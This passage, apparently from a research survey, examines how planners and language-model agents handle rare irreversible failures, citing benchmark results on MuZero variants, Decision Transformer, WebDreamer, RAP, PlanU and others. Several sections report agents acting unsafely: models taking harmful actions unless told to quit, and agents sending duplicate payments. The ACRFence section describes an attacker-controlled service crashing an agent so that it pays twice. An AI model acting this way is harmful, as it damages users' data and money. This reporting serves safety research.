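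Even with the right probabilities, a search can miss the rare branch, because Stochastic MuZero draws one event at random each time it passes a chance node. If all 50 simulations passed through the database change, the chance that none drew the loss would be 61%. With 800 simulations, it falls to about 0.03%. The learned value of the afterstate helps, since it can include losses that the search didn't draw. Rezende and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying each branch's value by its learned probability, so the loss gets its 1% weight no matter how rarely the search visits it.

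The number of codes also matters. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for such programs, uses 16 codes for each possible new tile in the game 2048, enough to give every tile in every cell its own code. If a designer allowed too few codes in an environment whose outcomes are harder to count, a rare loss might have to share a code with a harmless result.

A planner can also do this averaging without chance nodes. Guei's own program for 2048 learns a value for each afterstate that averages over the tiles that followed similar positions in training. To choose a move, it adds the immediate reward to this value. With some additional look-ahead, it averaged 625,377 points, compared with about 510,000 for Stochastic MuZero. Chance nodes become more useful when the agent faces a combination of action and risk that its value function has not already averaged over.

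The design is still in use. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a search that alternates between the agent's decisions and chance events, drawing each event according to its predicted probability, and combines it with a technique that makes training more efficient. The deterministic approach is also still in use, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) showed that a model with one prediction per action can still produce correct values.

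### Planners that start from the result they want

Decision Transformer, a 2021 program, treats planning as prediction. Its network learns from recorded runs to predict the next action, given the situation and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to earn. The user enters a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail no matter how much data the network has.

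Their simplest example has three actions, which the recorded agent used equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, an average of −2.5. The remaining gamble is worse still. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action preceded a return R is

p(a | R) ∝ p(a) · p(R | a)

For R = 1, the safe action gets twice the weight of the gamble because it earns 1 twice as often. The agent therefore plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third, for an average of 1 · 2/3 − 2.5 · 1/3 = −0.17. More data makes the network's estimate of those proportions more exact but doesn't change them.

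This calculation does not include the size of the possible loss. If the gamble lost 6 million instead of 6, the agent would gamble just as often. In the database example, suppose half the recorded changes had a backup. Of every 199 changes that kept the data, 99 had no backup, so an agent told to keep the data would skip the backup about half the time. An agent told to match the fastest successful run would always skip it. This approach is close to all-outcomes determinization, since the lucky result becomes part of the plan, but it gives less weight to results that need more luck.

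Paster and colleagues prove when conditioning on a goal is safe. An agent with unlimited data can reliably achieve the goal if and only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal achieved)

This means that knowing a run succeeded must give no information about the luck along the way. A high return usually violates this condition. The paper's own method, ESPER, groups the recorded runs so that the groups reveal as little as possible about luck, then replaces each run's return with its group's average. In the gambling task, a group might contain all the runs that used one action, so the winning gambles would be assigned the average return of −2.5.

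They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns a value for each action. The best possible average on each task was 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four with a careless opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL's perfect score on the gambling task shows that a learned average value is enough to avoid that trap. But CQL did worse than Decision Transformer on Connect Four, so averaging values didn't guarantee good play on harder tasks. The Connect Four opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and in half the recorded runs the player tried to exploit this. Decision Transformer's score on Connect Four is uncertain, because the paper's text gives the return-conditioned agent's best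 average as 0.2. On 2048, the return-conditioned agent didn't improve with twenty times as much data (5 million steps).

Villaflor and colleagues find the same problem in a planner that searches. Trajectory Transformer, also from 2021, predicts actions, states and rewards as one long sequence, as a language model predicts words, and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted returns. In their example, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0, and another leads to 6 or 4, an average of 5. Trajectory Transformer chooses the first action because one of its possible sequences ends in 10. Decision Transformer also chooses it when given a target return of 10, because no other action can produce that return.

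In this example, the model predicts every outcome correctly, and only the planner's choice among them is wrong, so a better model is not always enough. The robot world models had a different problem, which was that they predicted success for actions that would fail.

Villaflor and colleagues then tested the planners in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another, which brakes hard at the last moment in half the trials and speeds up in the rest. The following car can't tell which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. Over 100 trials for each of three training runs, the results were these:

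| Planner | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best driver's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, wider search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
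| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best driver in the recorded data | 78.6 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. A lower target return prevented the crashes, but the right target was hard to guess in advance. The default Trajectory Transformer was safe only because it discarded unlikely sequences and mostly copied the recorded drivers. With a wider search, it sometimes crashed because it could find the lucky sequence in which both cars kept going.

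SPLT Transformer, the paper's own method, separates what the driver chooses from what the world does. It considers up to 16 patterns of driving and 16 patterns of events, then picks the driving pattern whose worst predicted result is best, which is more cautious than averaging the results. It worked well here because both of the other car's behaviours were common enough for the model to learn.

The evidence was weaker in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On its dense-traffic test, SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of routes, compared with 95.3% for plain imitation of the recorded drivers, 92% for Decision Transformer when given the highest return as its target, and 89% for Trajectory Transformer. Implicit Q-Learning, which learns action values, completed 99%. On a harder set of routes, Decision Transformer had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than SPLT Transformer even when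 aiming for the highest return (1.7 against 1.9), and the scores varied widely between training runs.

### Planning as inference

Asking which actions usually precede a good result is a form of planning as inference. This approach treats success as if it had already been observed and infers the actions that led to it. In a common version, the probability of success rises exponentially with reward. If the calculation infers the actions and the chance events together, the value of an action is no longer the average reward, Σ p(s′) · r(s′), but

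ln Σ p(s′) · exp(r(s′))

The exponential gives good outcomes far more weight than bad ones. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, the formula gives 9.3 for a gamble between 10 and −10, and 5.4 for an action that yields 6 or 4. The gamble gets the higher value, although its true average is 0.

Rare losses almost vanish. If the reward is minus the number of minutes spent, changing the database without a backup has a value of

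ln(0.99 · e⁻⁵ + 0.01 · e⁻⁷²⁰⁵) ≈ −5.01

The 1% risk adds a penalty of only 0.01 minutes to the plan, which is the negative logarithm of 0.99. This penalty would be no larger if the data were more valuable. The same kind of penalty helped the climber on the roof because the 40% risk was large and the safe plan took only one extra step.

The bias depends on the units of reward. Dividing all rewards by a large number before taking the exponential makes the formula behave more like an ordinary average. In the database example, the agent would choose the backup only if the divisor were at least about 1,000 minutes. Keeping the probabilities of chance events fixed and inferring only the actions corrects the bias more reliably. The calculation must then include both good and bad chance outcomes at those probabilities, as Paster and colleagues' condition also requires.

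### Drawing many futures from a learned model

Other planners sample possible futures from a probabilistic model. PETS (Chua et al., 2018) trains several networks on the same task, and each network predicts a normal distribution over next states. It then samples a set of futures for every candidate sequence of actions and chooses the sequence with the highest average reward. Differences between the networks' predictions indicate where there is too little data to determine what will happen.

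Averaging over futures is the right goal, and it gives the right answer when the planner samples enough of them. With 20 futures per plan, however, 82% of the time none of the futures for the database change without a backup includes the loss. The change then appears to take 5 minutes, and the planner would skip the backup. In the other 18% of decisions, at least one future includes the loss, and the estimate jumps to at least 365 minutes. The planner would skip the backup this often even though its model is perfect and its estimates are correct on average.

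Comparing many plans makes this worse. Suppose the planner considers ten plans that all skip the backup and differ only in harmless details, with separate random draws for each. The chance that the draws for all ten include a loss is less than one in ten million, so the planner would almost always find at least one plan that looked safe because its draws happened to miss the loss, and would favour that plan. Using the same random draws for every plan would remove this extra bias, but the planner would still skip the backup 82% of the time.

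A planner can also miss a loss if its model assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the model predicts the share of rows that survive the change. All of them actually survive 99 times in 100 and none survive the other time, so the mean is 99% and the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. Under a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the chance of losing more than half the rows is less than one in a million, and the chance of losing a tenth or more is nearly one in five. If the harm rose in proportion to the rows lost, the average harm would still be correct. But if small losses were easy to repair and only a complete loss were a disaster, the planner would prepare for small losses instead of the complete one.

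The Dreamer agents, which Hafner and colleagues began to publish in 2019, also draw futures from a learned model, but mainly for training. The agent learns a policy and a value function from these simulated futures. Later versions predict discrete codes, so they can represent keeping and losing the data as separate outcomes. Training covers far more futures than a planner could draw for one decision, so a loss with a 1% chance will appear many times and can affect the learned policy.

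Dreamer's disadvantage is that most of the experience it learns from comes from its model. Its simulated futures contain a loss only if the model has learned to generate it, and if the model generates it at the wrong rate, the agent learns the wrong amount of caution. MuZero's value estimates, by contrast, reflect a loss that really happened even if no predicted state resembles it.

Researchers are still working on several of these designs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers the Dreamer line, ensembles of models with short simulations, and TD-MPC2, a more recent planner. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 predicts one next internal state per action. It plans a few steps ahead and relies on learned action values for everything after that. In Cosmos Policy, the robot model that Xu and colleagues tried to repair, the predicted value could also reflect a rare loss, but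 before the repair it barely separated failures from successes.

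## How language-model agents plan when actions can fail

MuZero can account for a rare loss because it learns its values from what followed each action. Language-model agents rarely have values trained on their task. They depend on what the language model learned from text and on how the surrounding program uses the model's answers. Some programs let the model act and read the result, some try actions on a website and then go back, and some ask a language model to predict what would happen. RAP comes closest to determinization, but the other designs can also miss a rare loss, for different reasons. Most experiments with random failures use ones that do no lasting damage, and agents often handle even those badly.

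### Acting and reading the result

The simplest design is the step-by-step loop of *ReAct* (2022). It adds language to the agent's set of actions, so at each turn the agent can either act on its surroundings or write a thought, which changes nothing outside its own text. The design contains no probabilities and no explicit model of outcomes, so it neither excludes rare results nor requires the agent to consider them. Before changing a database, a ReAct agent might write that the command could destroy the data and that it should make a backup first, or it might write that the next step is to run the command. Which one it writes depends on the language model and its instructions.

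*Reflexion* (2023) gives the agent a memory of past failures. It turns the feedback from each attempt, which may be only a score or a pass or fail, into a short written summary, which it adds to the prompt for the next attempt. On simulated household tasks, this beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning. Reflexion avoids one defect of FF-Replan, which never revised its model after a failure. But the agent can use the lesson only if it gets another attempt. Someone who loses the only copy of a wage statement may still miss the tax deadline, even after learning to keep backups.

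### Trying actions out on a website

A step-by-step agent can't take back a bad move, so a natural improvement is to let it explore several moves and keep the best. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a search that does this on working websites. It assumes a deterministic transition function, T: S × A → S, so each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. The search repeats these steps:

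1. Pick. The program takes the most promising page it has saved so far.
2. Score. A language model looks at the screenshots and judges whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failed (0). The program averages 20 such judgments.
3. Propose. The language model suggests up to five next actions.
4. Try. The program carries out each action on the site and saves the page it leads to.
5. Go back. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and repeats the recorded actions that led there.

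The program examines up to 20 pages, stopping early if one scores high enough, and then goes to the best page it has found. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the search raised the success rate on the VisualWebArena benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4%, and on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. Both benchmarks use private copies of websites, which a program can reset at any time.

If actions had random results, the search could mistake a lucky result for a good plan. Suppose the climber on the roof tries each option once in a perfect simulator before choosing. The unaided climb succeeds in 60% of rehearsals, and the climber then picks it because it is the shortest way down. In the other 40%, the climber sees the fall and calls for help instead. The real chance of survival is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 1, or 76%, which is higher than the 60% from both kinds of determinization but lower than the 100% from always calling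 for help. If the climber rehearsed the climb five times and kept the best result, at least one rehearsal would almost certainly succeed, and survival would drop back to about 60%. Keeping the best of many tries has the same effect as all-outcomes determinization, which lets the planner choose the outcome of each action.

A real website can't be reset, so a search that tries out actions there can do damage before it settles on a plan. Koh and colleagues give the example of placing an order, and they write that a deployed version would have to exclude destructive actions. They suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, hand-written rules for pages that are off limits, or a learned model for trying actions out in simulation. A classifier would recognize "place order" by its normal effect, but it could easily miss the database change, whose normal effect is harmless.

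### Predicting the next page in words

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, simulated actions before taking them because many actions on the web are irreversible. Their program, WebDreamer, prompts a language model for candidate actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a language model describes in a few sentences how the page would change, and is then prompted to score the simulated result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages each action's scores over several simulated futures, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process from the actual page that results.

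With GPT-4o as the simulator, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of the VisualWebArena tasks that Gu and colleagues used. An agent that acted without looking ahead completed 17.6%, and tree search completed 26.2%. On a test with 136 real websites, where tree search was not feasible, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37%. On the shopping tasks, tree search took an average of 11.4 steps on the site, while WebDreamer and the agent without look-ahead each took 4.5. If every step carried a 1% risk of an irreversible loss, the total risk would be about 11% over 11.4 steps and about 4% over 4.5.

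WebDreamer averages over several futures, so it doesn't follow a one-outcome rule. A single prediction can also mention more than one outcome. Gu and colleagues observed that GPT-4o's predictions often did. They also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, as a simulator, and it gave shorter descriptions of the main change. Dreamer-7B learned from 3.1 million recorded interactions, and its makers had filtered out the failed ones. Like the robot models trained on successful demonstrations, it may have learned little about failure.

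The scoring scale creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the simulator were perfect. The lowest possible score is 0, and a wrong click can earn it as easily as the loss of a whole database. Suppose that changing the database without a backup completes the task 99% of the time and destroys the data otherwise, while making a backup leaves the task on track. The averages are

change now: 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99
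backup first: 0.5

WebDreamer would choose the change, as it would for any risk of loss below 50%. FF-Replan's single-outcome version had the same threshold in the roof example, but it ignored the bad outcome, whereas WebDreamer scores it too mildly. If further work remained after the change, both options would count as on track. The change would then average 0.495 and the backup 0.5, a difference too small to detect from a handful of imagined futures. A cautious language model might still mark the change as incorrect because it skips a backup, but that would be due to a learned habit rather than the averaging.

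WebDreamer did best when it imagined one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three. Gu and colleagues traced this to imagined actions that suited the task but weren't available on the predicted page. After a few such steps, every option looked about equally good. The benefit of a precaution usually appears several steps later, so a simulator that gets worse at telling options apart as it looks further ahead is poorly suited to showing that benefit.

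### Keeping the most frequent answer

RAP, introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), is the closest match to determinization. It searches entirely within a language model's predictions, without interacting with the real environment. According to Deng and colleagues, it keeps only the most frequent prediction of each next state.

They illustrate the problem with a choice between two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing, so it earns 0.6 on average. A planner that considers only the most likely result of each purchase buys B, because 1 is more than 0.9. On average, it earns a third less than it would have by buying A.

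Asking more often makes this worse. Suppose the language model's predictions are perfect, so that 60% of its answers about stock B report a profit of 1. A planner can let the answers vote, as RAP does, or average them:

| Times the planner asks about B | Chance that the vote picks B | Average profit from voting | Average profit from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
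| 101 | 98% | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Both planners pay for the same predictions, and the one that votes turns better information into a worse decision.

Deng and colleagues also prompted RAP, and a simpler method that reasons in writing before it answers, to take uncertainty into account. Both still did poorly, as did Reflexion and DeLLMa, the method that forecasts hidden factors. The prompt couldn't help RAP much because the program still discards every answer except the most common one. That doesn't explain the simpler method's poor result, since it has no voting step. The task is also very small, and any model that multiplies 0.6 by 1 can solve it.

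Their own program, PlanU, gives each action its own node in the search tree, with a branch for each result that has occurred during the search. It stores the full distribution of returns for each action, but by default it chooses the action with the highest average return plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. On the stocks, PlanU learned that B was worth 0.6 and bought A. However, its search takes each next state from the actual environment, so to learn that a database change can destroy the data, it would have to make the change many times and lose the data at least once.

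### A guess written down as a fact

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more literal version of FF-Replan. Its agents look for a coin in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect. Some agents are told, for example, that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of buildings. In one design, the language model fills in the missing connections and writes them into a formal problem description. Metric-FF, a version of the FF planner, then finds a route to the coin. If the route goes through a door that doesn't exist, the simulator rejects the move and the model writes a new description.

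This is determinization followed by replanning, applied to hidden facts instead of random results. The formal language cannot mark a connection as probable, so the model must either include it or leave it out. The models relied most on the statistics with the highest percentages, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated these almost as facts. A route that depends on three independent guesses, each 86% likely to be right, works only 64% of the time, but the planner treats it as certain to work.

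The alternative was to plan only on what the agent had observed, move into an unexplored room, and then plan again. With three recent models, both approaches solved a similar share of the problems. When the agents that guessed had the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls to a language model but made far more failed moves. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed even more. In a set of household tasks, however, the agents that wrote formal descriptions failed less often when they guessed.

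A rejected move left the agent where it was, so a wrong guess only wasted time. Huang and colleagues recommend the cautious approach where failures are damaging or irreversible, as in running a laboratory protocol, but did not test it in such settings. This approach would also protect an agent only from wrong assumptions about the present, not from a random failure such as the one that destroys the database.

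### Blocks that sometimes don't move

The main test of PlanU used blocks world. Deng and colleagues made each attempt to pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block fail 20% of the time. They ran RAP and PlanU with three small language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the chance that a perfect plan would work if the agent never retried a failed step:

| Shortest solution | Mistral-7B: RAP, PlanU | Llama 3.1 8B: RAP, PlanU | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: RAP, PlanU | Perfect plan without retries |
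|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 89%, 100% | 95%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 64% |
| 4 steps | 51%, 80% | 55%, 84% | 72%, 82% | 41% |
| 6 steps | 17%, 56% | 26%, 52% | 20%, 46% | 26% |
| 8 steps | 0%, 22% | 18%, 24% | 20%, 20% | 17% |

PlanU beat RAP in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other two. Its advantage was largest on tasks of four and six steps.

A failed action left every block where it was, so this experiment measures how well agents cope with harmless failures. It can't show whether they overlook irreversible losses, because none can occur. Planning on the most frequent outcome is the right policy in these tasks. Retries raise the average number of attempts by 25% for every action, and so for every plan. The shortest plan that ignores failures therefore still needs the fewest attempts on average, and FF-Replan would solve these tasks perfectly.

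RAP's voting rule is therefore unlikely to have made it prefer the wrong plan. PlanU may have done better because it explored more widely, or because it tried action sequences in the real environment and learned which ones worked. The low scores on long tasks also indicate that the small models had trouble finding the right plan. An agent that had the right plan and repeated each failed step would finish an eight-step task in ten attempts on average, but neither program did much better than a perfect plan with no retries would.

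Most of the other tests of PlanU share this limitation. In a cooking game, chopping failed 20% of the time, and in a simulated house, appliances failed to open half the time, but neither kind of failure changed anything.

Travel planning came closer to a lasting loss, because a delay could ruin the later parts of a trip. Deng and colleagues based the delays on transport statistics, with about 19% of flights and 2% of trains running late, so an agent could reduce the risk by taking the train. PlanU covered the required parts of the trip in 38% of 45 tasks, compared with 22% for RAP. It met an average of 22% of the constraints on the trip, compared with 4% for RAP. But the scores combine every kind of planning mistake, so they don't show whether PlanU chose safer connections or was better at putting a trip together.

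### Failing to recover from harmless failures

FF-Replan recovered well from harmless failures. Language-model agents can be worse at this than that planner from 2004.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, tested GPT-4o as a ReAct agent in a simulated kitchen, where it assembled sandwiches and burgers. In one experiment, a cut ingredient could become whole again, with a 33% chance and at most once per run. The agent saw the current state at every turn and had only to cut the ingredient again. On six tasks that involved cutting, with ten runs each, its success rates were these:

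| Task | No random changes | Ingredient may become whole again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Average of the six rows | 46.7% | 8.3% |

The paper reports totals of 56% and 1%, which don't match the rows in its table. Successes fell from 28 of 60 runs to 5 according to the rows, which is still far too large a drop to be due to chance.

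The agent succeeded mostly when the ingredient changed back at once, because it was still at the cutting board and kept cutting. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take this as a sign that language models don't use feedback well. Their set-up may also have contributed, because the prompt's one worked example showed nothing going wrong and the agent retained only its last thought and action. A run also failed once it exceeded one and a half times the length of the shortest solution, and a late reversal could use up the spare steps. On a harder set of tasks without random changes, success rose from 11% to 17% when the agent got a second attempt with a Reflexion-style note about the first.

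A bigger test of recovery comes from Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*. They wrote 830 questions about databases and gave agents a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Each question had at least two separate solutions. In half the experiment, the program disabled the first suitable function that the agent called and returned a clear message that it was unavailable and the agent should try another. The share of correct answers fell for every model:

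| Model | All functions work | First choice fails | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Larger models answered more questions but were no more resilient to the failure. Some models also had trouble recognizing when a question could not be answered. When Wang and colleagues removed every function that could lead to an answer, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued until it ran out of turns.

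Even an agent that adapted perfectly would show part of the drop. When every function works, either solution works, but once the first choice fails, the agent must find the other one among thousands of functions. Failed searches for the right function accounted for 53% to 66% of all errors. When the prompt listed only the three relevant functions, the disabled function hardly affected Qwen 2.5. So the agents seem to have understood that a call had failed but struggled more to find a replacement.

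Neither experiment contains an irreversible loss. An unavailable function damages nothing, and if the tomato is still whole, the agent can try to cut it again. But these agents didn't replan reliably, and FF-Replan's good record on harmless failures depended on reliable replanning. The argument that expected outcomes and retrying are usually enough depends on it too. All of the agents used models from 2024 or early 2025, however, and models have improved a great deal since then.

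### When the right information doesn't lead to the right action

An agent might overlook a risk because its program drops the outcome or because its model never predicts it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines another possibility, that the model has the relevant information but the agent doesn't act on it.

They watched gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, make 3,194 decisions in a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. From the network's internal activity they estimated which state the model took itself to be in, as a probability q(s) for each possible state. From its past choices they estimated g(s), the value it placed on being in each state. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the gap for the chosen action a is

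R = max over a′ of { Σ q(s) · g(T(s, a′)) } − Σ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

The first term is the expected value of the best action according to the model's own beliefs and preferences, and the second is the expected value of the action the model took. A gap of zero means the model's action followed from its beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. It was still 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where the estimates of the model's position, key and door were all correct. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

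Some of the gap may come from the measurement. The estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The reports about walls also came from separate queries, so the model may not have used that information when it chose. Walking into a wall does no harm, either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent will ignore a serious risk it recognizes. But it is evidence that a model can correctly identify an action as dangerous when asked and still take it, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model will avoid the action.

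### Giving the agent permission to stop

Agents might act more cautiously if they were instructed differently. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 144 tasks with simulated tools for things such as banking, health records and door locks. In a typical task, the agent is asked to give a delivery person access to a house, but it isn't clear which of several people is meant. The researchers ran each of 12 model configurations with three different prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit, and the third said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked information. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

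Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. Spelling out when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
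| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks but lost almost no helpfulness, which was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

This is some of the better evidence that language-model agents can have a learned caution that FF-Replan lacked. The longer instruction didn't describe the particular danger, so the models that improved must have recognized many of the hazards themselves. GPT-5 was already fairly safe under the ordinary prompt and seldom needed to quit, but most of the other models took actions under that prompt that they avoided once the instructions required it. Bonagiri and colleagues call this tendency a "compulsion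 to act".

The hazards in these tasks come from vague instructions, which an agent can often spot by reading carefully. But a command with a 1% chance of destroying data may look perfectly clear. An agent that literally followed the instruction to quit whenever it can't rule out harm would not make the database change, but it would also not do many useful things. Quitting also leaves the job undone, while a ten-minute backup would protect the data and let the agent finish.

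### Newer models in a game of chance

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested more recent models in a game with randomness. The agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby cells. Moves fail up to 10% of the time, some of what the agent sees is wrong, and hazards spread from cell to cell. The agent can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells. In 50 games on the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38%, GPT-5.2 won 26% and Gemini 3 Flash won 32%.

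The stronger models scanned and measured mainly in the first few steps, then mostly moved. This approach is better than that of the Wumpus replanner, which never looked for danger. But the game's rules change every 25 steps, so early information goes out of date, and some agents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 averaged −28.3 points even in the large games it won, which suggests that it lost many points to hazards and long detours.

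A hazard in this game takes away points but doesn't end the run. All the difficulties were active at once in the main results, so the win rates don't show how the models would treat a single rare, avoidable danger. None of the experiments described here makes an agent choose, as in the database example, between a quick action that occasionally destroys something permanently and a slower, safe one.

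Such a test could count how often each agent makes a backup, which would distinguish an agent that never makes one from an agent that usually does in perhaps 20 runs. Counting data losses would take many more runs. At a 1% risk, the agent that never makes a backup would lose the data only about three times in 300 runs, and the other agent might by chance do no better.

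## What retrying does when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that keeps retrying will eventually succeed if its failures change nothing, as in most of the experiments with random failures. If an attempt can also destroy something, each retry risks a loss that no later attempt can repair, so an agent that never gives up will end every task in either success or loss.

### The risk of retrying until success

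Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, does irreversible harm with probability q, and otherwise fails harmlessly. The agent stops at the first success or the first harm. Let H be the chance that harm comes first. The next attempt does harm with probability q. With probability 1 − p − q it changes nothing, and the agent faces the same chance H again. Therefore

H = q + (1 − p − q) · H, so H = q / (p + q)

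In the database example, suppose the change can also fail harmlessly, perhaps because another user has locked a table. With a 1% risk of losing the data on each attempt, and 7,200 minutes needed to rebuild it, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts | Risk of loss per task | Risk of at least one loss in 100 independent tasks | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
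| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 67% | 79 minutes |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 86% | 141 minutes |
| 10% | 9.1 | 9.1% | Over 99.9% | 655 minutes |

An agent that weighs only its next attempt would calculate an expected loss of 72 minutes in every row. That is close to the actual expected loss when the change usually works, but only about a ninth of it when the change usually fails. The ten-minute backup is also worth more to an agent that retries, because one copy covers all the attempts. With unlimited retries, the rebuilding time above which a backup saves time on average falls from 1,000 minutes to 510 at a 50% success rate and to 110 at 10%.

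Limiting the number of attempts may reduce the risk only slightly. At a 50% success rate, an agent that stops after three attempts completes the task 86.5% of the time and loses the data 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% if it never stops. Whatever the limit, the agent averages one loss for every 50 successes, because the ratio of q to p is the same on every attempt.

A limit on retries matters much more if failures have a lasting cause. Suppose that on 90% of databases, the first attempt succeeds 99% of the time and destroys the data 1% of the time. On the other 10%, the change can never succeed, but each attempt still has a 1% chance of destroying the data. The first attempt then works about 89% of the time, about the same as in the first row of the table. But an agent that retries without limit will eventually destroy every database where the change can't succeed, which raises the overall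 risk of destroying the data to 10.9%. Stopping after ten attempts lowers it to 1.9%. One harmless failure is enough to identify such a database here, because the others never fail harmlessly. FF-Replan couldn't use that information, because it never revises its model.

### Repeating an action that already worked

Unlike FF-Replan, which always received the exact new state, an agent that calls tools over a network often knows only what the reply contains, and sometimes no reply comes. If a bank makes a transfer but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees an error, and trying again sends the money a second time.

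Let a be the probability that a call takes effect and the agent receives confirmation, and b the probability that it takes effect without confirmation. By the same reasoning, an agent that repeats the call until it receives confirmation will duplicate the effect at least once with probability b / (a + b). If a is 90% and b is 2%, this happens in about 2.2% of tasks. In these tasks, the last message the agent sees is a confirmation, so it has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

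Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a spending limit to $500 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but sending $500 twice sends $1,000. Payment services often prevent duplicate payments by using a unique reference for each request. If a service receives the same reference again, it returns the earlier result and moves no money. This works when an ordinary program resends exactly the same request, but a language-model agent may write a new request with a new reference, which the service would treat as a separate payment.

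### Restoring the agent but not the outside world

The problem is worse if the agent has no record of its first request. Many agent programs save checkpoints so that the agent can resume from an earlier point after a crash or a mistake. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's own state but does not undo what it has already done to outside services.

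In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent creates a reference and makes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it creates a new reference and sends another $500, which the bank accepts as a separate payment.

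Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without one did. The researchers placed the checkpoint right before the payment, so the result shows that the mistake is easy to produce but not how often it happens in ordinary use. If the program had created the reference earlier and saved it in the checkpoint, the bank would probably have recognized the repeat.

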